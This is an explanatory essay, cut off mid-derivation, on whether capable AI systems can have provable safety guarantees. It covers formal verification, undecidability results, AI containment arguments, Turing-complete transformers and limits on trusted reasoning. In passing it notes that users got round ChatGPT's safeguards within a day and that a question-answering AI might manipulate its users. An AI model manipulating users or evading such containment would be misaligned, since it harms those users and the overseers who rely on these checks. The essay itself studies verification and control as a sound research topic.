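# Is there a fundamental tradeoff between general capability and verifiable safety guarantees?

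## What is a safety guarantee, and what would trade off against it?

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a proof that the system meets a stated requirement, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it does not. A good test record is weaker because testers can try only a finite number of cases, whereas a proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including those nobody thought to test. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science in which engineers prove that hardware or software meets a written specification. Chip designers use it routinely, and researchers have also applied it to complex software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, a general-purpose operating-system kernel that researchers checked mathematically against a formal specification to give a strong guarantee against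 crashes and unsafe operations.

The most capable AI systems have no guarantee of that kind. Their developers test them, invite outsiders to attack them, and fix the problems that turn up. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. The lack of a guarantee may be an accident of how the technology developed. It may also be that systems necessarily become harder to prove safe as they become more capable, meaning that they perform better across a wide range of tasks.

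### The four parts

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the standard picture of verification. A procedure called the verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. The verifier returns yes if the system meets the specification and no if it doesn't. A no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the specification. A guarantee therefore has four parts: the system, the specification, the assumptions about the environment, and the verifier. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) writes the claim as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that in environment E, the system M satisfies the specified property P.

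The claim is conditional on E, the model of the environment. If E leaves out something that happens in the world, the system may fail even though the mathematics is correct. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list all the variables that matter. Engineers usually handle such gaps in their knowledge by letting the model include more behaviour than is possible, but on a city street that would produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless.

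For a sorting routine, these parts are easy to state. The specification requires that, for every input list, the output contain exactly the same items in ascending order. This covers infinitely many inputs and needs few assumptions beyond a computer that executes instructions correctly and has enough memory. But even a specification this short can be wrong. If it omits the requirement that the items stay the same, a routine that always returns an empty list can be proved to satisfy it.

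No formula exists for the instruction "give harmless answers" to a chat model, and one is hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues, who propose a family of designs called guaranteed safe AI, explain that whether a piece of advice does harm depends on facts about the person and the world. The specification therefore needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond to what the system does. Requiring instead that the model never give advice it "believes" to be harmful would take a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. The word "harm" is also vague in borderline cases. A measurable stand-in may track harm well in ordinary cases but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the stand-in.

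A verifier is *sound* if it never passes a system that violates the specification, and *complete* if it passes every system that meets it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Safety depends mostly on soundness, because an unsound verifier can pass systems that violate the specification, while an incomplete one only fails to pass some that meet it.

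Computing time also matters. A problem is *tractable* if an algorithm can solve it in time that grows at most polynomially with the size n of the input, for instance as n². Time that grows as 2ⁿ increases much faster. At n = 30, n² is 900 and 2ⁿ is about a billion; at n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ has 31 digits. Some questions are *undecidable*, meaning that no single algorithm answers every case correctly, however long it runs.

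### Guarantees of different strength

The proof about sorting is a worst-case guarantee, because it holds for all inputs. A probabilistic guarantee bounds the chance of failure, which depends on how often each input occurs. Wing observes that nobody wants a proof for all distributions of data, since engineers build a model for the distributions that real-world phenomena produce. Someone then has to specify which distributions the proof must cover and defend that choice for unseen data.

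Errors in the assumptions also lower the guaranteed probability of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof that the system stays safe for n steps relative to that model. The proof then supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system stays safe in reality. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, that lower bound is about 37 percent. Testing has a similar weakness. A million miles of autonomous driving without an intervention suggest a low failure rate, but that inference no longer holds if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them.

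How hard it is to specify safety depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Nobody can write down mathematically what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian, so a car's vision network has no full specification. Seshia and colleagues therefore advise engineers to specify the whole car, for example by requiring that it keep a minimum distance from any object while in motion. That requirement is easy to state and does not mention machine learning. For the chat model, widening the boundary makes specification harder. A proof about the network alone covers which outputs follow which inputs, but harm depends on what happens after someone reads the output. Proofs about the parts of a system also do not automatically combine into a proof about the whole. Seshia and colleagues noted that engineers had theories for combining such proofs in digital circuits and embedded systems, but not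 yet for systems built with AI.

It also matters whether engineers design a system and its proof together, an approach known as correct by construction, or a verifier has to work with a finished system that was built without proof in mind. Rice's theorem, the best-known impossibility result in this area, concerns algorithms that must judge arbitrary programs. Builders don't have to judge arbitrary programs and can drop any design they can't prove safe, though dropping designs may have drawbacks too.

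### Three meanings of "fundamental tradeoff"

It is easy to guarantee that a useless system is safe. A car that never leaves the garage never follows another car too closely, and a chat model that returns only blank responses never gives harmful advice. A meaningful tradeoff therefore has to concern systems that stay useful, and people who claim there is one may mean any of three things.

The claim that there is a fundamental tradeoff may mean that guarantees are logically impossible above some level of capability. Proving this would require a theorem with capability among its premises. A theorem about all programs is not enough, because it applies equally to weak and highly capable programs. A single highly capable system with a proof of a useful property would refute the claim, at least for that property.

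Or they may mean that guarantees exist, but that the computing time, human labour or loss of performance they involve grows faster than capability. Results in complexity theory limit what any algorithm can do in the worst case. Researchers have to measure how large a system today's verifiers can handle, how much accuracy a system loses to become verifiable, and how both figures change as systems grow. These measurements go out of date quickly, since a better method can change them without contradicting any theorem.

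The remaining possibility is that nobody can write down the property we want. Dalrymple and colleagues report that engineers routinely write specifications for automated controllers, but that this becomes harder as systems operate in more general and open-ended settings. Wing adds that we can verify only what we can formalise, and that transparency and ethics may be impossible to formalise. The relevant evidence is how well proposed formulas for terms such as "harm" have held up when people looked for counterexamples. Faster verifiers would not help, and a theorem is unlikely to settle the question, because no proof can establish that a formula captures what people mean by an ordinary word.

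### An older tradeoff, in knowledge representation

Researchers in knowledge representation, the part of AI concerned with storing facts so that a program can draw conclusions from them, debated a tradeoff of this sort in the 1980s. In *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Levesque and Brachman (1985) argued that any program that reasons automatically and correctly either can represent only limited kinds of knowledge or may need an unbounded amount of reasoning. In first-order logic, the standard formal language of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", no algorithm can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts. Without "all" and "some", the question becomes decidable, but no one expects a tractable method for it.

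Their explanation is that an expressive language lets its user leave things unsaid. If a database records that Bill is Sue's parent, a program can simply look it up. First-order logic can also record that either Bill or George is Sue's parent, and a program that reasons from such a fact may have to consider both cases. Brachman and Levesque (2005) calculate in their teaching slides that thirty either-or facts can produce about a billion combinations of cases.

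The sharpest result came from *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984), published the same year as the first version of the general argument. Brachman and Levesque studied a small language for descriptions such as "person each of whose male friends is a doctor". The task was to decide whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. For a stripped-down version of the language, they gave an algorithm, proved it sound and complete, and showed that it runs in time proportional to the square of the input's length. Adding one operator, which narrows a relation by type (for example, from "child" to "male child"), made the same task co-NP-complete. Computer scientists strongly believe that such problems have no polynomial-time solution. Brachman and Levesque called this jump in difficulty a "computational cliff".

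Other additions left the task tractable. These included operators for counting and for chaining relations, which together can express "a person with at least two grandchildren", even though they looked at least as likely to make the task intractable. So in these small languages, the difficulty of reasoning depended on which operator was added and did not rise smoothly with expressiveness. Nebel (1988) drew a more pessimistic general conclusion, that such reasoning is intractable for any system with a non-trivial description language. His proof also applied to KANDOR, a system that others had conjectured to be both complete and tractable.

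Researchers accepted the theorems but disagreed about what to do about them. Levesque and Brachman favoured restricted languages, arguing that a robot that needs to know whether it is raining cannot wait indefinitely for an answer, and that nobody seemed able to say what an average case looks like. In *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (1991), Doyle and Patil replied that the restricted languages were too poor for general use. They argued that users who could not define ordinary concepts had to invent workarounds outside the system, which brought the intractability back. They also rejected judging systems by worst-case time, and wanted designers to weigh the resources needed to produce an answer against its value. Much of the field settled on description logics, which are fragments of first-order logic. According to *Knowledge Representation in Bicategories of Relations* (2017), their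 designers made them decidable, though not always in polynomial time.

Brachman and Levesque's result concerns expressiveness, the range of things a language can state or a class of systems can compute. Capability is how well a system performs, and a system restricted to a less expressive language may still perform its tasks very well. Applying the result to AI safety therefore requires a further argument connecting expressiveness to capability.

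### Floridi's conjecture

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has tried to state the tradeoff for AI as a whole. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, treats an AI mechanism M as a function f from a set of inputs I to a set of outputs O, and gives it two scores. Certainty is one minus the error probability on the worst input:

C(M) = 1 − sup Pr[f(x) ≠ Spec(x)], over all x in I

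Here Spec(x) is the correct answer for input x, so C(M) = 1 means that the system never errs. Scope is

S(M) = K(I) + K(O)

where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given object. The conjecture is that some constant k > 0 exists such that every "sufficiently expressive" mechanism satisfies

1 − C(M) · S(M) ≥ k

The claim is that the product of certainty and scope never exceeds a fixed number smaller than one. Critics usually write it in the equivalent form C(M) · S(M) ≤ k, with k between 0 and 1. If it were true, a system with perfect certainty would have to be narrow, and a system with wide scope would have an error rate that engineering could not reduce to zero.

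Floridi offers this as a conjecture. He cites Brachman and Levesque, undecidability results, and theorems on the limits of learning as forerunners, but none of these entails the inequality. He writes that, if forced to bet, he would expect the tradeoff to survive as an empirical regularity.

*No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) disproves Floridi's formula under both standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity. In the version where no valid program may be the beginning of another, every program is at least one bit long, so every system has a scope of at least two. If a system is right at least half the time on its worst input, the product of its certainty and scope is then at least one, which violates the bound. Floridi's own example of safe narrowness, a calculator for single digits, violates it too. For the other version, Immediato picks a set of outputs whose shortest description is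 as long as one likes and fixes a correct answer from that set for each input. A system that returns exactly those answers has a certainty of 1, and its scope can be made arbitrarily large.

A defender could say that such a system is just a lookup table and so is not "sufficiently expressive". But Floridi does not formally define the phrase, and Immediato argues that excluding such finite systems would also exclude the examples that motivated the conjecture. The counterexample removes a supposed logical barrier, but it has little practical use, since nobody could compile a table of correct answers to everything people ask a chat model. It also doesn't show how much a system would have to give up for a safety guarantee.

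Measuring scope by Kolmogorov complexity also has problems. Immediato (2025) objects in *Epistemic Trade-Off* that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so no engineer or regulator could check a system's scope. The measure also fails to capture breadth. A chat model accepts every sequence of words up to some length, and a short program with a vocabulary list can print that whole set. A long enough list of random numbers has a higher complexity, so it would count as the wider domain.

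For safety, though, the definition of certainty matters more. C(M) measures only whether every answer is correct, so a system could be free of error without anyone being able to prove it. A safety specification usually requires much less than correctness everywhere. Floridi himself recommends hybrid designs, such as a car with a formally verified braking controller and a neural network for vision that sometimes errs. The proof about the brakes can hold even though the car as a whole has a certainty below 1. That proof covers only how the controller responds to the signals it receives, so it would still hold if the vision network missed a pedestrian, but it wouldn't guarantee that the car brakes for them.

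## Do the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out safety guarantees?

Floridi counts undecidability results among the forerunners of his conjecture, and several authors have used them to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a highly capable AI system. The theorems are undisputed, but people disagree about what they imply for systems that people build. The theorems rule out any single method that judges every possible program correctly, but they leave open whether a proof of safety exists for a particular AI system.

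### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program halts on an input if it eventually finishes, and otherwise it runs forever. The halting problem asks for one algorithm that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether the program halts. Running the program and waiting isn't enough, because a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such algorithm exists. A short version of the proof goes as follows:

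1. Suppose the algorithm exists, and call it H.
2. Write a program G that takes the text of a program as its input. G uses H to find out whether that program halts when it receives its own text. If H answers yes, G goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, G stops.
3. Run G on its own text. If H answers that G halts, G loops forever. If H answers that G runs forever, G stops. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

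In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend on what a program computes (such as whether it doubles every number it receives) and not on how its code is written (such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines). A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem states that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

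Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it has the property "never outputs a forbidden message". We could then test whether any program A halts on an input x by writing a program B that runs A on x and then outputs the forbidden message. B lacks the property if A halts on x and has it if A runs forever. Checking B would therefore solve the halting problem, so the checker cannot exist. The general proof has the same form. A program that loops forever without output either has the property in question or lacks it. We choose a program Q for which the opposite is true, and let B run A on x and then behave like Q. Checking B would again show whether A halts.

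### Harm that depends on another program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this construction to AI that far surpasses the most gifted humans. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether running program R on data D will harm humans, and a second function that blocks the run if so. They then define a program, HaltHarm, that takes an input I and a Turing machine T, which is a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. HaltHarm first runs T on I, which cannot hurt anyone because a Turing machine has no connection to the outside world. If T halts, HaltHarm then calls a procedure that harms humans. Harm occurs exactly when T halts on I, so a version of Harm that was correct for every program would solve the halting problem.

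The program HaltHarm is two lines long and needs no intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues bring capability into the argument only by separately assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on data as complex as the state of the world, and that its language contains an operation that harms humans. From this they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. They also dismiss verification methods that work only for restricted classes of programs, arguing that problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change are too large for machines with such restrictions.

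Under their assumption, the machine will run any program it receives, including one that calls the harmful operation. It is easy to show that such a machine is unsafe, because a single input proves it, but no algorithm can decide for every input whether that input leads to harm. A machine that can run any program may also be limited in what it can do. If its only output is a screen, no algorithm can predict for every input whether the screen will ever show the number 7, but the machine certainly won't open a lock it isn't connected to. It is harder to rule out harm by people acting on what they read on the screen, and Alfonseca and colleagues rightly point out that even a system that only answers questions might manipulate its users.

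Similar claims still appear in journals. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, argue from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable for sufficiently general AI. They recommend relying on a variety of competing agents that keep one another in check. Their experiments measured how readily models changed their opinions in ten ethical debates among language models, totaling 1,029 comments. The experiments give no evidence about whether a particular system can be proved safe.

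### Proofs for particular programs

The main reply to Alfonseca and colleagues came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem concerns a procedure for arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine runs arbitrary programs, but CSER replies that its designers could build it not to. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, and we don't conclude that people are unpredictable in principle. CSER concedes that complex AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice.

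Developers don't write modern AI systems line by line, but the systems that training can produce are still a far narrower class than all programs. Training only adjusts the numbers in a network whose design the developers chose beforehand. Every network of that design does the same fixed amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces, so none can loop forever inside that calculation. A verifier still has to deal with whatever network training produces, and throwing away an expensive one that fails verification is a serious loss.

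A verifier can also answer "don't know". For example, it could search for a proof of safety for an hour, pass the program if it finds one, and otherwise give up. If its proof rules are correct, it is sound. Rice's theorem implies only that a sound verifier that always finishes must fail to pass some safe programs. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best case is a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Those errors can all be safe programs that the verifier turns down, in which case no harmful program gets through. We can't tell from the theorem how many useful programs would be turned down.

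Programmers can also choose a language in which every program halts. One way to guarantee this is to fix the number of repetitions of every loop before the loop starts. The proof assistant Rocq likewise rejects any function that it cannot recognise as terminating. These restrictions remove the halting problem for programs in the language, but they don't by themselves make the programs' other properties decidable.

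### Machines that must halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the undecidability argument but draw a more constructive conclusion from it. They assume that someone has written a judge, a function that takes an AI system's input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. Rice's theorem then implies that no verifier can decide for every AI model whether all its outputs satisfy the judge. They illustrate this with a model that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the model's own code, and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned".

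Melo and colleagues advise building models from parts with known guarantees instead of trying to check arbitrary models. If the basic parts have a property, and every permitted way of combining them preserves it, every finite combination has it too. For example, one layer of an ordinary neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers halts. If the input is also limited to L bits, one could test the model on all 2^L inputs and check each output with the judge, but that would take far too long. They suggest instead a filter that runs the judge on each output and substitutes a harmless stock answer whenever the judge rejects it. As long as the network and the judge both halt, everything the filtered system outputs is guaranteed to pass the judge. The stock answers may make the system less useful, and the judge's criteria still have to match what people mean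 by harm.

An AI agent, a system that acts in repeated steps that each depend on earlier results, can break this guarantee, because each call to the model may halt while the loop around it never does. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. In the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), they also propose scoring the system by U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that rises with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter guarantees halting, but the formula does so only if the system maximises U. Relying on the formula therefore requires showing that a trained system pursues the goal its designers specified, which is the problem Melo and colleagues set out to solve.

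Melo and colleagues also write that once halting is decidable, so are the other non-trivial properties. This is true only if the inputs are limited as well. Take any program A, and write a new program that receives a number n, runs A for n steps, and outputs a forbidden message if A has halted by then. The new program halts on every input. It is safe on all inputs exactly when A never halts, so no algorithm can decide its safety for every choice of A. If n is capped, an algorithm can check every case up to the cap. Melo and colleagues assume inputs of fixed length in their example, and decidability there depends on that assumption as much as on halting. They note that decidability is only a starting point, since a system whose alignment is decidable may still be misaligned.

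A deployed language model has such a cap. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its context window limits how many it can take in at once. It also stores numbers with finite precision. If we count random choices as part of the input, the model computes a finite function, with one output for each of finitely many inputs. Every property of that function is decidable in principle, because an algorithm could go through every input.

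The number of inputs shows how little this helps in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of one million, there are 100,000 choices for each of a million positions:

(10^5)^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000

That is a 1 followed by five million zeros. Including shorter inputs adds only about a thousandth of a percent. A computer testing a billion billion inputs per second for the age of the universe would test fewer than 10^36, so any guarantee for such a model has to come from reasoning about many inputs together.

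### From one finite machine to all of them

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a restriction to finite machines doesn't solve the problem. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them.

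The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M: the order of the time steps, the symbol in each memory cell at each step, the rule for each move, and a final step at which M halts. If M halts, its run fits into a finite table, which is a finite structure that makes the sentence true. If M never halts, no finite structure makes it true. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore eventually list the negation of M's sentence whenever M runs forever. Running M detects whether it halts, so running M and the algorithm in parallel would solve the halting problem.

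Gumbau Mezquita concedes that safety is decidable for any one fixed finite structure, although he argues that checking even one can take impractically long. He objects to Melo and colleagues that a guarantee has to hold for all finite hardware configurations, of which there are infinitely many, because a system that modifies itself may end up in any of them. But a developer who certifies a system for machines with up to a given amount of memory, and doesn't run it on anything larger, has only finitely many cases to cover. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also rules out only a general method for all sentences, just as Rice's theorem rules out only a general method for all programs. Particular sentences can still have short proofs that cover every finite structure. For example, it is easy to prove that any finite set of objects arranged in a line has a last member.

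The "safety-generality tension" in his paper comes from a second argument, about self-modification. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether the successor will be safe if and only if the present program is. Under his assumptions, no algorithm can decide this for every program. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety, and such a system is no longer general by his definition.

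That conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem assumes that the modification rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and a designer would try to avoid such a rule. Consider a program that outputs 1, then rewrites itself to output 2, then 3, and so on. It never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that it never outputs a negative number. A system could likewise rewrite everything except a fixed filter on its outputs. Gumbau Mezquita notes that his theorem no longer applies if the system may make only a small, fixed set of changes, though he counts this as a loss of self-improvement. His definition of generality also differs from the usual meaning of capability, since a model that could do every human job but never modified itself would count as narrow.

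He also argues that a verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only finitely many behaviours, so a system can always misbehave in a case the verifier didn't inspect. This is true of testing, but a verifier that reads the code can prove claims about infinitely many cases. For example, it can prove that a program whose only instruction is "multiply the input by two" outputs an even number for every whole-number input, without running the program.

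### When a language model is Turing-complete

A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a program can, given enough time and memory. Researchers have proved many Turing-completeness results about transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A single pass through a transformer does a limited amount of computation, but in chain-of-thought reasoning a model can also write out intermediate steps and read them back, using the text as memory.

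Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that a transformer of fixed size and precision can carry out any computation if its context window can grow as needed. They treat the window as a queue in which the model reads at the front and writes at the back. The window has to grow only with the memory a computation uses, not with the number of steps. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) extends this to models that pass their internal states through the same layers several times before writing a token. With L such passes, a window about L times shorter is enough. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) describes a single transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt, again with an unlimited window. The existence of such a transformer doesn't imply that training would produce one.

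Cui, Wei and He (2026) object in *Position* that many of these proofs don't describe a model that anyone deploys. The proofs let the window or the numerical precision grow with the input, which in effect means using a different model for each input length. A fixed model's computing power depends on how the system handles text that outgrows the window. Its memory is constant if it replaces old text with a summary, and proportional to the input length if it works through the text as a queue. In either case, an algorithm can decide whether a run on a given input halts, because the run must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state. Whether such systems behave well on inputs of every length is still undecidable in general, unless the input length is limited.

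External memory makes a larger difference. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved that no single transformer with finite precision can do exact arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length, even with written reasoning. One reason is that the numbers encoding a token's position repeat once the text is long enough. They also showed that for any Turing machine, there is an agent that computes the same thing using a finite-precision transformer, a memory module and simple tools. An agent that can run Python code and store files without limit is therefore Turing-complete. Cui and colleagues observe that this is true of any transformer, because Python alone is enough. Turing-completeness is a bad measure of capability, because a poor model with Python counts as Turing-complete while a much better model without tools does not.

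Real agents don't have unlimited storage either. A one-terabyte disk holds eight trillion bits, so it has 2^8,000,000,000,000 possible states. An agent with that disk and limits on its running time and input still computes a finite function. The undecidability theorems apply strictly only to an idealised agent without these limits. Melo and colleagues accept that real computers are finite, but reply that the limits should be small enough to matter in practice. They suggest around 2^80 steps, since even a one-megabit memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, far too many to go through.

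### The cost of predicting a bounded program

The argument behind the halting problem also applies to programs with a time limit. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program and input, whether the program outputs a forbidden message within T steps, and always took less than half of T to do so. We can then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, outputting the message only if the checker predicts that it won't. For large T, this program finishes within T steps, so the checker is wrong about it. A checker that is right about every program must therefore sometimes take about T steps, which is roughly how long it takes to run the program and watch. For an agent that computes for weeks, such a check could take weeks for a single input.

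This limits how quickly a program can be checked, and it applies to finite machines as well as idealised ones. But it too is a worst-case result about arbitrary programs, and the program that forces the long check contains a copy of the checker. Programs with a simpler structure can take much less computation to predict. For example, a program that starts at 0 and adds 2 a trillion times never reaches an odd number, because 0 is even and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. Being even is an invariant here, meaning a property that is true at the start and that every step preserves. The proof has two steps however many times the loop repeats. Proofs about large programs, such as seL4 and the CompCert compiler for the C language, also use structure to avoid running every case.

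The people who wrote those programs had reasons to expect each part to work, and the proofs make those reasons precise. Training, by contrast, adjusts billions of numbers to improve a score, and nobody has a separate reason for the value of each one. A trained network may behave safely on every input without anyone knowing an invariant that would prove it. Neither Rice's theorem nor the bounded argument settles whether short proofs exist for such networks.

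## Can a system be accurate, trusted and as able as a human?

Despite the halting problem, a system can avoid ever giving a wrong answer if it may say "don't know". In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved that, under their definitions, such a system cannot match people on every problem if people also trust it.

Here, a system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct, although it may abstain on any question. People trust the system if they assume it is accurate, whether because of a proof, a test record or both. A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. People may not trust an accurate system because they lack evidence about it, and they may trust one that makes mistakes.

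The 2025 version used "safe" to mean accurate and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan dropped both terms in the 2026 version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. The new wording fits the theorem better, because a system that gives only true answers may still help someone build a weapon, and one that makes arithmetic mistakes may harm nobody.

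### The Gödel program

The main task in the proof is to decide whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it finishes on every input. A system A reads the program's text and answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". Suppose first that A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program G, which they name after the logician Kurt Gödel:

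1. G runs A on G's own text.
2. If A answers "well-behaved", G goes into an endless loop.
3. If A gives any other answer, G returns 0 and stops.

As in the proof about the halting problem, either definite answer would be wrong, because G does the opposite of what A answers. An accurate A therefore has to answer "don't know", and then G stops. So G is well-behaved, and anyone who trusts A to be accurate can prove it with this short argument. They have solved an instance that A cannot, so A does not reason at human level. If A is inaccurate, the proof fails, because A might answer that G is well-behaved, and G would then run forever.

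The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes never finish. In this version, instead of running A, G receives a program P and a record of a run of A on P, and checks that every step in the record is one that A could take. If the record is invalid or doesn't end in "well-behaved", G returns 0. Otherwise, G runs P on the same pair of inputs and returns P's output with the word "Not" in front.

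Checking a finite record always finishes. If A is accurate, every program that G then runs also finishes, so G is well-behaved. Suppose there were a valid record in which A calls G well-behaved. Given its own text and that record, G would have to return its own output with an extra "Not" in front. No finite output can satisfy this, so G would run itself forever and A would be wrong. An accurate system therefore has no chance of calling G well-behaved, since any chance, however small, would mean that a valid record exists.

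### Planning, search and probabilities

The same construction works for planning, where the task is to find moves that lead from a start to a goal, or to prove that there are none. Panigrahy and Sharan treat each step of a program as a move and stopping as the goal. They write a program that stops only if A answers that the program never stops. An accurate A can't give that answer, so the program runs forever and the goal can't be reached. People who trust A have a short proof of this, while A answers "don't know".

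A planning problem may have infinitely many states, but Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for finite graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The task is to decide whether a route exists from one point to another. For any T, they construct a graph on which an accurate, trusted system has to answer "don't know" if it runs for less than about T steps. Yet there is a short proof that no route exists, and its length doesn't grow with T.

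The 2026 version extends the result to every non-trivial semantic property, including whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. Like the model Melo and colleagues describe, the program in the proof misbehaves only if A calls it harmless. This version requires A to always finish and never enter a harmful state itself.

Giving probabilities instead of definite answers doesn't help either. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system A calibrated if, whenever it answers "halts" with some probability p above zero, the program's true probability of halting is within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". They write a program that runs A on the program's own code many times to estimate whether p is above or below one half. The program loops if p seems to be above one half and halts if it seems to be below. With p = 0.8, for example, it halts at most 1 percent of the time, and with p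 = 0.3 at least 99 percent. If p is exactly one half, the estimation usually never ends, and the program halts at most 10 percent of the time. Every p above zero would break calibration, so a calibrated A can never answer "halts" for this program, even though the program then halts with a probability of at least 99 percent.

### How much ability the system loses

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that these are worst cases and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. Their definition of human-level reasoning is very strict, since a system fails it by missing a single instance. A system that answered every question about programs except the one about G would be far more capable than any human programmer but would still fail the definition.

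Whether a system meets the definition also depends on what people believe about it. The human proof that G finishes assumes that A is accurate. Until people trust A, they can prove only that G finishes if A is accurate, and nothing prevents A from proving that too, so G is not yet a reason to deny that A reasons at human level. Once people trust A, they can prove that G finishes, and G becomes such a reason, even though A gives exactly the same answers as before.

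People have the same kind of blind spot. A program could show Alice its own code, ask her whether it will stop, and loop forever if she types "yes". If Alice never makes a false claim, she can't type "yes". Her colleagues trust her, so they can tell each other that the program will stop once she gives any other answer. They can say this without being better programmers than she is.

Like the colleagues, a second AI system, B, can correctly call G well-behaved if it assumes that A is accurate. But one can write another program that contradicts B in the same way, and B cannot solve that one. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the same is true of retraining, since a new version of A that has learned to solve the old G has a new G of its own. This can be repeated forever, but each time the instance in their proof is a program written to contradict the newest system.

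Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, more speculatively, that programs which call the system in this way may be plausible once systems are general-purpose. A coding model may well have to review software that calls the same model. Such a call causes no problem by itself. If A always finishes, a program that runs A on the program's own text, prints the answer and stops is well-behaved whatever A answers, and A can correctly classify it as well-behaved. The problem arises only when a program does the opposite of what A predicts. An attacker could write such a program deliberately, but a reviewer that approves only programs it can prove well-behaved would reject it, and users would lose very little useful software.

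The argument resembles an older one by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Lucas (1961) and Penrose (1989) argued that humans can see that such statements are true, and so have mathematical insight that no machine can have. The main objection, which goes back to Turing, is that humans can't be certain that their own reasoning is sound either. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem covers only systems that are accurate and that people assume to be accurate, and the human advantage comes entirely from that assumption. They say they are not claiming a difference between humans and every AI system.

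### Löb's theorem

A can't remove its blind spot by assuming its own accuracy. If it reasoned "I am accurate, so G finishes" and answered "well-behaved", G would loop. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 describes a similar limit for formal systems, which derive statements from axioms by fixed rules. A formal system that can do basic arithmetic can describe its own proofs. Löb showed that such a system can prove "if this system can prove S, then S" only for statements S that it can prove anyway. A system that proved this for "0 = 1" would be worthless because it could also prove that 0 = 1.

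The derivation needs three rules, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists as the Löb conditions. Whatever the system proves, it can also prove to be provable. It can prove that this is so. And it can prove that if "X implies Y" and X are both provable, so is Y. The derivation also uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then S". It then goes as follows:

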